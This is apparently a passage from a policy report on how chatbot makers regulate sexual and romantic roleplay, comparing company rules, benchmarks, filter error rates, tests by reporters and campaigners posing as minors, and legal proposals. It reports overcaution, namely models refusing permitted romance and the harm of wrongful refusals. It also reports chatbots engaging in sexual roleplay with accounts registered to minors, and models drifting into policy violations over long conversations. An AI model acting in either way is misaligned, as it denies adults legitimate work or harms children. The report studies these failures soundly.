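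To apply these rules, OpenAI has to identify which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company automatically moves users into the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) had said that the company would treat users as teenagers when it was unsure, and offer adults a way to prove their age. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager therefore loses access to romance as well as erotica until they verify their age.

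### Four other companies

Other companies use different tests. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibited sexually explicit content and listed "erotic chats" separately from depictions of sex acts and content about fetishes or fantasies. Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI, dated December 2024, barred content created for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification, with possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.

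xAI, the maker of Grok, had the most permissive rules of the group. Its acceptable-use policy of January 2025 barred pornographic depictions of real people's likenesses and the sexualisation of children, but not erotica in general. Character.AI, the companion service in the *Garcia* lawsuit, told reporters in 2024 that it did not allow graphic or specific descriptions of sexual acts. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

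These rules would treat Marta's scene by the lamp differently. If she only tells the traveller that she wants him to stay, the scene easily passes Character.AI's test because nothing in it is graphic. Under Google's policy, the answer depends on why the user wants the scene, which may not be clear from the text. Under Anthropic's, it depends on whether a suggestive exchange with no sex act counts as an erotic chat. xAI's policy does not apply, since Marta is neither real nor a child.

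Google's wording comes closest to the *Miller* test. Its restriction on content made for sexual gratification resembles the test's prurient-interest requirement, and its exception for art resembles the test's protection for work with serious value. But Google does not require that content be offensive by community standards or that a work be judged as a whole, so its policy can exclude much writing that would not be obscene under *Miller*.

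### Meta's sample replies

Meta's rules instead paired sample prompts with sample replies and marked each reply acceptable or unacceptable. They appeared in *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that guided the staff and contractors who trained Meta's chatbots. Reuters published parts of it in August 2025.

According to Reuters, the standards allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe sexual acts to a child during roleplay. In one of the pairs about children, a user who mentions being in high school speaks to the chatbot as a lover. The standards allowed a reply with physical affection and a declaration of love, but not one that described sex.

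Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, Meta later said it would train its models to avoid sexual flirtation with minors and would keep minors away from custom chatbots that users had designed for sexual roleplay. In September 2025, Business Insider reported on newer guidelines, which barred romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play a minor.

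The content of Meta's old standards was indefensible, but using sample replies had advantages. A rule against "inappropriate" conversations with children would have sounded stricter but given contractors little guidance. The sample replies showed exactly what Meta would accept, which is why the leak was so damaging. A vague standard could have permitted the same conversations without outsiders being able to tell.

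Paired samples also suit dialogue, because the meaning of a reply depends on the message before it. "I'll stay", for example, can be innocent or sexual depending on the question it answers. A pair works best when its two replies differ in only one respect, so that a reader can see what made the difference. Meta's high-school pair did this fairly well, since the difference was the description of sex. OpenAI's train story was weaker because it omitted the deciding words.

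A pair still covers just two turns, so it would not reveal a problem that builds gradually. Forty replies can each be acceptable and only slightly more sexual than the last, yet lead to a scene that no drafter would have approved if shown it whole. Samples can also be too easy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec have overdetermined answers, meaning that several reasons support the same answer, so they give little guidance on hard cases. An older example, about sex between a high-school freshman and his teacher, has the same flaw because a model should obviously refuse. A more useful example might involve an adult character recalling a first kiss at sixteen.

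### What the wording leaves open

OpenAI has published the most detail, so its rules are the best place to look for gaps.

| Rule | Does it treat roleplay separately? | Does calling the text fiction help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors (Model Spec, October 2025) | No | No |
| Erotica (Model Spec, October 2025) | No | Only in an artistic or other suitable context |
| Under-18 Principles (December 2025) | Yes, if it is first-person and romantic or sexual | No |
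| *Usage policies* (November 2026) | Yes, if it is "underaged" and sexual or violent | Not stated |

The word "underaged" in the last row could describe the user, the character or both. OpenAI placed the phrase in a list about teenagers' use of its products, which suggests the user. On that reading, an adult who asks a model to play a child in a sexual scene still breaks the rules, but under the clause on sexualising children. For violence, the reading changes the result. An adult writing a war story with a sixteen-year-old soldier would break the rule only if "underaged" describes the character. Meta's newer guidelines avoid this problem by naming the two situations separately.

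The erotica rule doesn't specify how much text to assess. A model "generates" one reply at a time, so explicitness is presumably judged reply by reply. But the exception depends on context, which comes from a much longer stretch of conversation, and the rule doesn't indicate how far back a model should look. The model may also have lost the context that supports the exception, since OpenAI warned that ChatGPT may cut older material from very long conversations without the user noticing.

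OpenAI's erotica rule lists text, sound and images, but for adult users it does not distinguish between narration about a character such as Marta and Marta's own speech to the user. In October 2025, OpenAI added a separate root-level section that discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. Its examples include emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. How the section applies to a fictional character is less clear. If Marta says that she cannot bear the traveller to leave, a reader of a novel would take it as characterisation, but a lonely user who has talked to her every night for a month might not.

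OpenAI's clause also does not define "erotica" or "artistic", and Google's policy does not define "pornography". The train story shows that being fictional is not enough to make a context artistic, but it does not show what else is needed. Possible criteria include length, plot, a stated plan to publish and a literary style, and each would favour different users. Requiring a plan to publish, for example, would favour professional novelists over people who write for themselves, a distinction the *Miller* test does not make.

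OpenAI's ranking of instructions partly addresses drift. Under it, a model's own earlier messages have no authority and should not influence how it interprets higher rules, so a heated reply at turn 60 does not justify an explicit one at turn 61. On paper, this prevents a story from weakening a rule in small steps. It does not settle what happens when a scene begins within the artistic exception and gradually leaves it. If a novel's plot stops at turn 100 and the next thirty turns contain nothing but sex, the context stops being artistic somewhere in those turns, but the rule gives the model no way to tell where.

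Developers cannot loosen the erotica rule, but they may be able to influence how it applies. Instructing the model to allow explicit scenes has no effect, but telling it that the app is a workshop for published novelists, with manuscripts attached, provides facts relevant to whether the context is artistic. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but the model cannot check whether the workshop exists, just as it cannot check the claim when a user's first message is "this is for my novel".

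### Judgment and refusals

OpenAI defends leaving such matters to the model, arguing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models improve they should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". No policy could list every turn a story might take, and a rule precise enough to apply mechanically would probably ban the love scene in a good novel or allow a bad imitation of one.

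OpenAI has also defended written default instructions, explaining in the October 2025 Model Spec that working everything out from general principles is impractical for a model and makes its behaviour less predictable. Predictability matters to users of roleplay because they can plan around a firm limit, whereas a refusal partway through a scene that the model accepted yesterday wastes the work that led up to it.

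*OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on the company's community forum, makes roughly that complaint. One user reported that ChatGPT had said it would never allow explicit content, despite Altman's promise, and asked what counts as erotica. A chatbot's description of its maker's plans is poor evidence of those plans. The thread's title is also only partly right, because the usage policies don't mention consensual adult erotica, while the Model Spec bars it in most contexts. But the user's question was a good one, and that month's Model Spec contained no definition that would have answered it.

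Some of the complaint is still valid on a careful reading. OpenAI said in its February 2025 announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, that it intended the Spec's section on limits to cover every reason for a refusal. If so, a model that refuses to write a non-explicit love scene between adults is making a mistake by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and models from several companies have responded inconsistently to sexual requests in tests.

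Deciding whether a particular scene belongs to a serious story takes judgment, since judges and juries have never reduced that question to a formula either. But OpenAI should specify whether "underaged" refers to the user or the character, and whether a rule about emotional reliance applies to fiction, rather than leave those points to judgment. It could settle each in a sentence without making its models more rigid.

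Users also have little recourse when the judgment is wrong. A bookseller can appeal a court's finding that a book is obscene. OpenAI lets people appeal when they think it has mistakenly enforced its policies against them, but a refusal in the middle of a scene does not suspend an account or lead to a finding against anyone. The user may never learn whether the model applied the erotica rule, misjudged their age or made some other error.

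## How consistently do models and filters apply the rules?

A model that refuses to write Marta's scene may be applying a strict rule correctly or a lenient rule badly. The company has to rewrite the rule if the rule is at fault, but fix its software if the model departs from a sound rule. Many tests report a single error rate that combines both problems.

### From a written rule to a reply

Companies build rules into a model mainly through examples. Staff, contractors or another model write replies that fit the rules, and training makes similar replies more probable. In one set of examples from *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a paper on reducing mistaken refusals, the replies to a request about an illegal sexual act give the same explanation and differ only in where the sentence declining to help appears. When a user types a message, the trained model generates what training has made probable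 rather than looking up the rule, so it may still refuse a permitted request that resembles forbidden ones.

A moderation classifier works separately from the model. It typically gives a text a score for each category, and the company chooses the score at which it blocks. A company that blocks at 0.5 will stop a love scene that scores 0.6 for sexual content, but one that blocks at 0.7 will not. A company can also paste its policy into the prompt of a general model and ask it whether a conversation breaks the policy, which lets the company change the policy without retraining anything.

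Users rarely learn which of these methods stopped a reply. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical.

### One turn or the whole session

Suppose a service allows romance with adult users but not with minors, and a character says, "Stay with me tonight." A filter that reads only this reply has to treat it the same way every time, and neither setting is right in all of these cases:

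| Earlier in the session | What the rule requires | If the filter allows the reply | If the filter blocks the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult user has been flirting with Marta | Allow | Correct | Wrongful refusal |
| The user said at turn 3 that she is fourteen | Block | Missed harm | Correct |
| The user plays a dying man, and the character is his wife | Allow | Correct | Wrongful refusal |

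A filter that reads the session has the information to tell these cases apart. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that several moderation systems, including Meta's Llama Guard, now take in the conversation rather than only the latest message. This takes more computation because, unless the software saves its earlier work, the filter must reread the whole conversation at every turn. Over a 200-turn conversation, it would process 20,100 turns, compared with 200 for a filter that reads each turn once.

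Tests that stop after one reply miss some failures. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply met the requirements but a later one broke one. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. They often answered harmless early questions correctly but failed to adjust when the conversation escalated. Some also became too cautious with users who meant no harm.

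Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, measured how conversation length affects whether models follow content policies. Simulated users held 6,300 conversations with seven models, starting innocently and then steering towards sexual content, misinformation or violence. Models broke the relevant policy in 3.39% of single-message tests and 6.69% of conversations. The rate rose from 5.7% when conversations could last five turns to 7.9% when they could last seven, and the researchers concluded that safety declines as conversations get longer.

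Their figures also fit a simpler explanation. If every reply has the same chance *p* of breaking the policy, the chance of at least one violation in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at about 1.17%, this gives 5.7% for five turns and 7.9% for seven. The models may therefore have been no weaker at turn seven than at turn one, but had more chances to fail. At the same rate, about nine in ten 200-turn roleplay conversations would contain a violation. The rate in ordinary use may differ, because most users are not trying to cause a violation and the models in this test are old.

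### What counts as sexual content

An error rate also depends on the definition of sexual content behind it, and researchers define it very differently.

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) grades responses on eleven topics from level 0 (safe) to level 4. For sexual content, level 1 includes health education and non-graphic descriptions of romance. Level 2 includes brief, non-explicit nudity and personal accounts of sexual trauma. Level 3 includes erotic fantasies and condom advertisements, and level 4 includes both very detailed sex scenes and sexual enslavement. The grades suit a company that wants to allow mild text and block explicit text. They are less useful for distinguishing consensual from non-consensual content, because a scene between willing adults can get the same grade as one about enslavement, although a separate topic covers sexual crimes.

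Jindal and colleagues used one policy for sexual language that "may be arousing, erotic, violent, or illegal". It covers descriptions of sexual activity "with or without consent", so an erotic story and the promotion of sexual slavery both count as violations. The policy is also hard to apply consistently. Its list of potentially harmful language includes discussing sexual health in a classroom, but a second part permits sexual health information and sex advice. In a sample judgement, the model that graded the conversations marked advice about bondage equipment as harmful, though the second part could be read as allowing it.

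Three other sets of rules differ again in what they allow. *UniSAFE* (2026) bars all erotic description and treats sexual violence as a separate category. *SHARD* (2026) sorts content by consent and also removes "fabricated intimate scenarios about real people", which would cover a fan's roleplay with a chatbot version of the performer Vanniall. A sample policy in *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) lets a model answer explicit requests with either a refusal or a toned-down version, so two models could both follow it and still treat the same user differently.

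| Rules | Explicit scene between willing adults | Explicit scene in which one character is coerced |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Level 3 or 4 | Usually sexual crime, graded by detail and attitude |
| Jindal and colleagues | Violation | Violation |
| *UniSAFE* | Barred as explicit description | Barred as sexual violence |
| *SHARD* | May remain | Coercion removed |
| *Compliance2LoRA* | Refuse or tone down | Refuse |

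These differences can make a filter look worse than it is. Across all eleven topics, the classifier that Yin and colleagues trained flagged 96.7% of level-4 responses but only 19.3% of level-1 responses. They had not trained it to treat level-1 responses as unsafe because doing so hurt its results on other tests, probably since other policies consider such text safe. Under their rubric, a filter that allows a chaste love story makes an error, even though most companies' rules allow such a story.

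People don't apply the grades uniformly either. When several annotators graded 200 responses, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yin and colleagues also found that existing filters' confidence that a response was unsafe was only weakly related to how severe the response was. A company that raises the score at which it blocks text from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore let through some severe text along with the mild text it meant to allow.

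### When a request counts as mistreatment

The label on a category can also mislead people who later use the data. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for users who insulted, threatened or tried to coerce chatbots. One of its eight categories, "sexual coercion", uses ten keyword patterns that match phrases such as "erotic roleplay", "dirty talk" and "sexually explicit". Nearly all the patterns match ordinary requests, and none requires a threat or an earlier refusal. One matches "nsfw" (not safe for work) anywhere in a short message, so it would match "nothing nsfw, please".

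Zeng and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. They call the category "solicitation pressure", keep it separate from insults and threats, and exclude fiction and roleplay scripts when they check whether a match is genuine. A Claude model did this check and accepted 57 of 78 flagged messages (73.1%). But it was asked whether the user had really made the kind of statement the category targets, so a plain request for erotica could pass. The figure is decent evidence that the patterns find requests for sexual text, but poor evidence that the requests were coercive. The model also saw each message without its conversation, so it could not tell a first request from a fifth one made after four refusals. Among the keyword categories, humans checked only profanity.

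After correcting for false matches, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the chatbot. The corrected rate for "sexual coercion" alone was 0.32%, so that label has a large effect on the total. It matters less for their main finding, that users are more likely to be hostile after a chatbot apologises, because a separate harassment classifier showed the same pattern. They also suggest screening opening messages when choosing training data. Using the sexual patterns for this would discard conversations with adults who had only asked for a love scene.

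### A test of four chatbots

*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) compared how four models handled sexual requests in April and May 2025. Twenty prompts requested romantic or sexual roleplay, five at each of four levels, from watching a sunset together to graphic sex. Another eight requested information about sexuality, and four were unrelated questions. (The paper mentions four types of prompt but lists only these three.) Lai scored the roleplay replies from 0 (complete refusal) to 4 (describing or strongly implying sexual activity).

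| Model | Response to the roleplay prompts | Score on a mildly suggestive prompt | Score on an explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused all 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Wrote romance and steered explicit requests towards it | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wrote detailed romance, gave mixed responses to explicit prompts and refused graphic ones | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Varied between similar prompts | 4 | 1 |

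The scores measure how far each model went, so a high or low score is not necessarily an error. Claude was the most consistent, but it refused even to plan a romantic date in character, which a ban on sexually explicit content does not require. GPT-4o's responses roughly matched OpenAI's distinction between romance and erotica. DeepSeek's worst replies would fail under almost any rule, because they promised to keep things respectful and then described intimate touching.

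Twenty roleplay prompts are too few to support precise comparisons, and Lai says the results may not generalise. The account of DeepSeek is also inconsistent. Lai quotes its reply to prompt 11 as an example of sexual engagement but gives it a score of 1, which means a polite refusal. For prompt 13, Lai reports a flat refusal in one place and a sexual reply in another.

The companies have since replaced all four models. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) reports a larger, more recent test that included three of them. The researchers asked six models about 400 books, half of which people had tried to remove from American schools or libraries, often over sexual content. The models refused in only 30 of 40,800 responses. They instead added warnings, which were 8 to 15 percentage points more common for the challenged books.

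This near-absence of refusals suggests that a sexual subject alone is not enough to trigger a refusal. It does not show that the models had become more willing to write erotica, because discussing a novel is very different from playing a lover. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) comes closer to roleplay, since it examines erotica in five companion apps, but it focuses on their interface design.

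### Can a filter follow a policy it has just been given?

A policy in a prompt can include exceptions that a fixed category can't, but the filter has to apply them correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations on ten subjects, including sexual content. For each conversation, a model had to list every broken rule.

The test has three levels. A roleplay service's policy might look like this:

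- At level 0, each rule stands alone, for example "No explicit scenes."
- At level 1, rules interact, for example "Explicit scenes are allowed when the user supplies a manuscript for correction."
- At level 2, the policy has a similar structure but uses invented concepts that the model must learn from the prompt.

The percentages below show how often a model found exactly the right set of broken rules:

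| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, given the whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, asked about one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A typical conversation broke about six rules, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong, so GPT-5.5 could fail almost half of the simplest cases without missing the harm in them. If the correct answer is rules 1 to 6 and a model lists rules 1 to 5 and rule 9, it fails on the exact score even though it found five of the six violations. Zhang and colleagues therefore also divided the number of wrongly added and missed rules by the number of rules that appear in either list, which gives 2/7, or 29%, in this example. On that measure, GPT-5.5's error was 10.3% at level 0 and 30.8% at level 2.

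Level 1 most resembles a real policy on sexual content, since companies write exceptions for art or education but do not usually invent new concepts. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a model built to apply custom policies, almost never got level 1 exactly right when given the whole policy at once. It did far better when software gave it one rule at a time with the related exceptions, so much of its difficulty was in combining the rules.

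Most of the models' errors at level 1 involved exceptions. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, and overlooked other parts of the conversation that ruled it out. If a policy had an exception for artistic work, a model could make this mistake when a user merely claims to be writing a novel. At level 0, models sometimes treated a quoted or negated statement as the chatbot's own view. In roleplay, a model making the same mistake could treat a character's line "I would never do that" as evidence that the character did it.

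The results have some limits. AI models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the correct answers, though human experts agreed with over 90% of the sample they reviewed. GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of cases, which Zhang and colleagues left out of its scores. Such refusals would be a serious weakness in a filter on sexual content, which has to assess the text it is meant to block.

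### Accounts posing as minors

Reporters and campaigners have tested finished services by pretending to be children. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that it had held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots over several months. Meta's assistant and characters made by users engaged in sexual roleplay with testers posing as minors. Meta objected to the tests and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to under-18s over 30 days. It also stopped accounts registered to minors from using its main assistant for sexual roleplay.

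Meta's figure and the Journal's findings can both be correct. Meta's 0.02%, or one in 5,000, is a share of all responses to teenagers, including those about homework or football. The Journal deliberately looked for sexual conversations, so its tests cannot show how common they are. Neither source reports how often a chatbot turns sexual when a teenager starts a romantic roleplay, which would be the most useful number. If teenagers received 50 million responses in a month, 0.02% would still be 10,000 sexual responses.

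In September 2025 the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative published a test of Character.AI. Adult researchers using accounts registered to children talked with 50 characters for a total of 50 hours. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classified 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. Character.AI replied that the groups had not consulted it before publishing, and that it was reviewing the report and would adjust its controls if appropriate. The count depends on what the researchers considered harmful and which characters they chose, so it does not measure an average teenager's experience. But the company could not blame users for lying about being adults, because the accounts were registered to children.

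Some of these failures came from the rules themselves. Meta's old internal standards barred a chatbot from describing sexual acts to a fourteen-year-old but may have allowed it to declare its love. Similarly, Character.AI's ban on graphic descriptions of sex would not stop a character from flirting with a child or asking them to keep a relationship secret.

Telling a chatbot one's age does not always stop sexual roleplay. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, described a character that began flirting during a roleplay and continued with sexual language and unwanted touching after the user said they were underage. One account can't show how often this happens. A filter that read only the character's latest reply would have missed the user's stated age.

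*SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots with and without instructions based on OpenAI's rules for teenagers, including an instruction to avoid romantic roleplay. Its 32,555 simulated conversations are a much larger sample than in either the campaigners' or the reporters' test. But the conversations were about self-harm, medical advice and unhealthy reliance on chatbots, so they do not show whether the instruction to avoid romantic roleplay works.

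### Missed harm and wrongful refusal

A filter can always miss fewer violations by blocking more text. In the sexual conversations that Jindal and colleagues ran, Llama-2-7B broke the policy 4.4% of the time and refused 71.5% of the time, while Mistral-7B broke it 20.7% of the time and refused 10.5%. Every simulated user was trying to obtain a violation, so the test did not measure how often either model would refuse an ordinary adult who wanted help with a love scene.

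Wrongful refusals harm people. Lai points out that unpredictable limits affect sex educators and romance writers. *Me and My Bot* (2026) recounts that many users felt a loss when the companion app Replika removed its erotic features, and that the company reversed its decision. These harms are harder to count than harmful replies because a refusal doesn't produce a shocking transcript that a newspaper would print.

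Suppose 10,000 users start a romantic roleplay and 200 of them are minors. A filter that stops 95% of the minors and wrongly stops 5% of the adults will block 190 minors and 490 adults. The filter is still worth having, even though most of the people it blocks are adults, because a minor it misses may go on to have a sexual conversation with a character designed to keep them talking. A blocked adult loses a scene, and can get it back if the service offers a reliable way to prove age.

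The same error rate is much harder to justify when the purpose is to keep willing adults from reading explicit fiction. If the system fails to block a scene, an adult reads something they asked for and that the law almost certainly allows, while a wrongful refusal may stop a novelist halfway through a chapter.

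## What would a standard written for dialogue have to specify?

The four competing proposals for governing sexual text from chatbots are to revive obscenity law, to let adults choose once they have proved their age, to regulate how chatbots treat their users, and to leave the limits to companies and their customers. Each addresses a real problem, but none specifies what a model should write when the user playing the traveller at Marta's inn types "go on".

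### Strengthening obscenity law

*Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age* (Candeub, 2026), written for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, makes the conservative case for regulating obscenity online. Adam Candeub is general counsel of the FCC but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that American lawmakers extended obscenity law to each new medium, from cheap printing to telephones, radio and film, until the Supreme Court broke the pattern by rejecting three federal internet laws. He believes that widespread obscenity makes a society less open to marriage. Since *Paxton* upheld age checks, he hopes judges will allow more regulation and prosecutors will bring *Miller* cases in conservative communities and against large platforms such as Google.

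The *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Mike Lee of Utah, would change the definition of obscenity. In a one-page summary, Lee asks which community's standards, and which state's law, should apply to online material. The bill avoids the question by dropping community standards and patent offensiveness. A picture would be obscene if it appealed to prurient interest, showed a sexual act "with the objective intent to arouse", and lacked serious value.

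Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Redefining Obscenity* (2025) objects that this would cover any depiction of sex meant to arouse someone. That slightly overstates the change, because work with serious value would stay lawful. But the patent offensiveness test protects most ordinary pornography today, and courts would probably treat it as a constitutional requirement that Congress can't remove. LegiList's *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* shows no action on the bill since its referral to committee in May 2025.

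The bill's new definition covers only a "visual depiction", so obscene text would still fall under the *Miller* test. Federal law also bans certain obscene communications made "with intent to abuse, threaten, or harass another person". The bill would delete that phrase, which would extend the ban to messages between willing adults. The ban might still not apply to chatbots, because the existing law excludes interactive computer services from the devices it covers.

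Even a much stricter obscenity law would give a model little guidance. In an article discussed on the law blog The Laboratorium (2024), the legal scholar Kendra Albert describes how *Miller* made community standards a question of fact for juries. Juries give no reasons, so their verdicts produce few rules for later cases. *Do You Know It When You See It?* argues that judges are also poorly placed to assess artistic merit. It proposes giving obscenity full First Amendment protection while limiting where and when vulnerable audiences could see it.

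Candeub replies that hard cases are rarer than critics pretend, because only someone feigning ignorance could confuse *Ulysses* with *Debbie Does Dallas*. His reply is convincing for a novel and a pornographic film, but less so for Ilse and Corvin's 200 turns, which have a plot, a betrayal and twelve explicit messages. Candeub also concedes that *Miller* probably ended most censorship of writing with any claim to literary seriousness, so his programme could succeed completely and still barely affect text roleplay between adults.

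### Letting adults choose behind an age check

When OpenAI's plan to allow erotica drew criticism, Sam Altman replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI later postponed the plan but told Axios that it still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026.

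*Free Speech Tradeoffs and Roleplaying Chatbots* (Calvert, 2025) makes a legal argument for the same position. Two families had asked a court to take Character.AI offline until the company fixed its alleged dangers. Calvert argued that such an order would sacrifice the lawful speech of more than 20 million monthly users to protect a few. He praised the company's decision to run separate models for teenagers and adults, although it came after Sewell Setzer's death.

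This approach depends on checking users' ages. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) warns that accurate methods, such as identity documents, threaten everyone's privacy, while young people can easily get around many of the others. EFF, a digital-rights group, adds that databases of identity documents attract thieves and that many people have no current document. Estimating age from behaviour avoids the need for documents, but Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) put the error rate of ChatGPT's age prediction above 10%.

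Candeub offers a technical answer to the privacy objection. A bank could place a small file in a customer's browser that confirms only that the person holds an account, and a website could read it without learning the person's name. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving one fact without revealing others, could do the same more securely. Either method would help chatbot users even more than visitors to pornographic websites, because a roleplay log can reveal far more about someone than a list of videos. But the bank's file is tied to the browser, not the person using it, so a child using a parent's laptop would pass the age check.

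*Paxton* found that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards* doubts that this finding clearly extends beyond material that is obscene for minors. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots deserve weaker protection anyway, because they respond to individual users and are not public squares. His argument is hard to reconcile with *Sable*, in which the Supreme Court protected indecent telephone messages that each caller heard alone.

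Congress is moving towards age checks. In June 2026 the House passed a package that would require them on commercial websites that distribute obscene material, according to Rep. Mary Miller's *House Passes Rep. Miller’s SCREEN Act as Part of Child Online Safety* (2026). Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee has unanimously approved the GUARD Act. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, cautions that chatbots do not fit easily into rules written for platforms.

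### Regulating design and interaction

Supporters of design rules worry less about explicit words than about the user's relationship with the chatbot. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, advises lawmakers to "target design features rather than content". It identifies four features of concern: flattery, human-like presentation, tactics that prolong a conversation, and weak ways of ending one. Such a rule would not depend on how explicit Marta's scene became, but it might apply if she pleaded with the traveller every time the user tried to log off.

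Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, would combine age gates and content filters, which they call "locks and blocks", with rules about unhealthy relationships and ways to hold providers accountable. They also want an open-ended duty of care, because a company that controls someone's artificial companion has power over that person, and a list of banned outputs does not limit that power.

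Other scholars would adapt existing law. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero would let users sue over defective designs and missing warnings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026). Law professor Clare Huntington would borrow from family law and ask whether a user can easily leave, as Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* explains. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* proposes that chatbots appear less human to children by default.

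These rules may be too vague to follow. The GUARD Act's definition of a companion refers to emotional interaction, and EFF argues that a homework helper could meet that definition by telling a student "good question". Companies facing heavy penalties would block children rather than work out fine distinctions. Under an open-ended duty of care, a company would have even less notice of what it must do. There is also little research showing that these features cause harm across the population, as JCOTS concedes.

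Design and content are hard to separate in roleplay too, because Marta's pleading is both a design feature and a line of dialogue. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the First Amendment protects such lines through the rights of the developer and the user. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, replies in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that output is not automatically protected just because it counts as speech. JCOTS answers the complaint about evidence by pointing to social media, where legislators waited too long to act. It recommends passing laws now and reviewing their effects.

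That is a good argument for rules about reminders, memory and time limits, which legislators can revise without deciding what a character may say. But these design rules can't replace a rule on content, because a service could follow all of them and still generate an explicit scene for a fifteen-year-old.

### Leaving the line to companies and users

FIRE describes a "User Empowerment" view, in which harm comes from how people use AI and not from the tool. On this view, the law should punish harmful uses and otherwise leave people alone. Companies set their own limits, and users choose a service that suits them. Joanne Jang, who helped write OpenAI's first Model Spec, took a similar position in 2024, saying people should have "maximum control" as long as they don't break the law or violate other people's rights. Reason (2024) reports that she ruled out deepfakes entirely.

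Bernstein (2026) objects in *From Bans to Recalls* that no companion company can act safely alone, because it would lose users to rivals that keep them talking. She compares the proposed bans on companions for children to product recalls, which set a minimum standard for every seller. OpenAI's retreat from erotica is partial evidence against her objection, since worried investors helped push the company towards caution despite growing demand. But a futurist interviewed by Axios expected smaller firms to take over the market, which is roughly the competition Bernstein fears.

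Users may also have trouble learning what the limits are. In 2024, researchers at The Future of Free Speech found that companies' broad and vague rules often restricted lawful speech. The group's 2025 report, *That Violates My Policies*, says some models had become more open by April 2025 but still calls the rules "vague and shifting." Its tests covered controversial requests in general, so they do not measure how companies treat erotica.

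Defenders of company rules can reply that a bad policy only blocks an adult's roleplay scene, and the company can revise it within weeks, whereas a bad criminal law can send someone to prison. This argument is persuasive when applied to adult users, but much less so when applied to children, who are poorly placed to judge which service is safe, or to living people whom a chatbot impersonates without their knowledge.

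### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration, and no legislature or company has adopted it. It combines the age check from the second approach with a rule from the third about the character's relationship with the user.

1. The provider judges each new reply together with the continuous story it belongs to, including the character descriptions and any earlier session that the story continues.
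2. Text is explicit if it describes a sexual act in physical detail. A kiss, a declaration of desire or a scene that stops at the bedroom door is not explicit.
3. A verified adult may turn on explicit text, in narration and in first-person roleplay. For a user of unknown age, the model may write romance in either form but nothing explicit. If the provider knows or has good reason to believe that a user is under 18, the model may narrate a non-explicit romance but may not speak as a romantic or sexual partner.
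4. Every character in a sexual scene or a first-person romance must be an adult at that point in the story. The provider considers descriptions and behaviour as well as the stated age. If these conflict, or if a user raises a character's age other than by letting time pass in the story, the model does not write the scene.
5. The model does not write a sexual scene about a living person whom readers could recognise, or play that person as a romantic or sexual partner, unless the person has agreed. A new name or the label "fictional" makes no difference.
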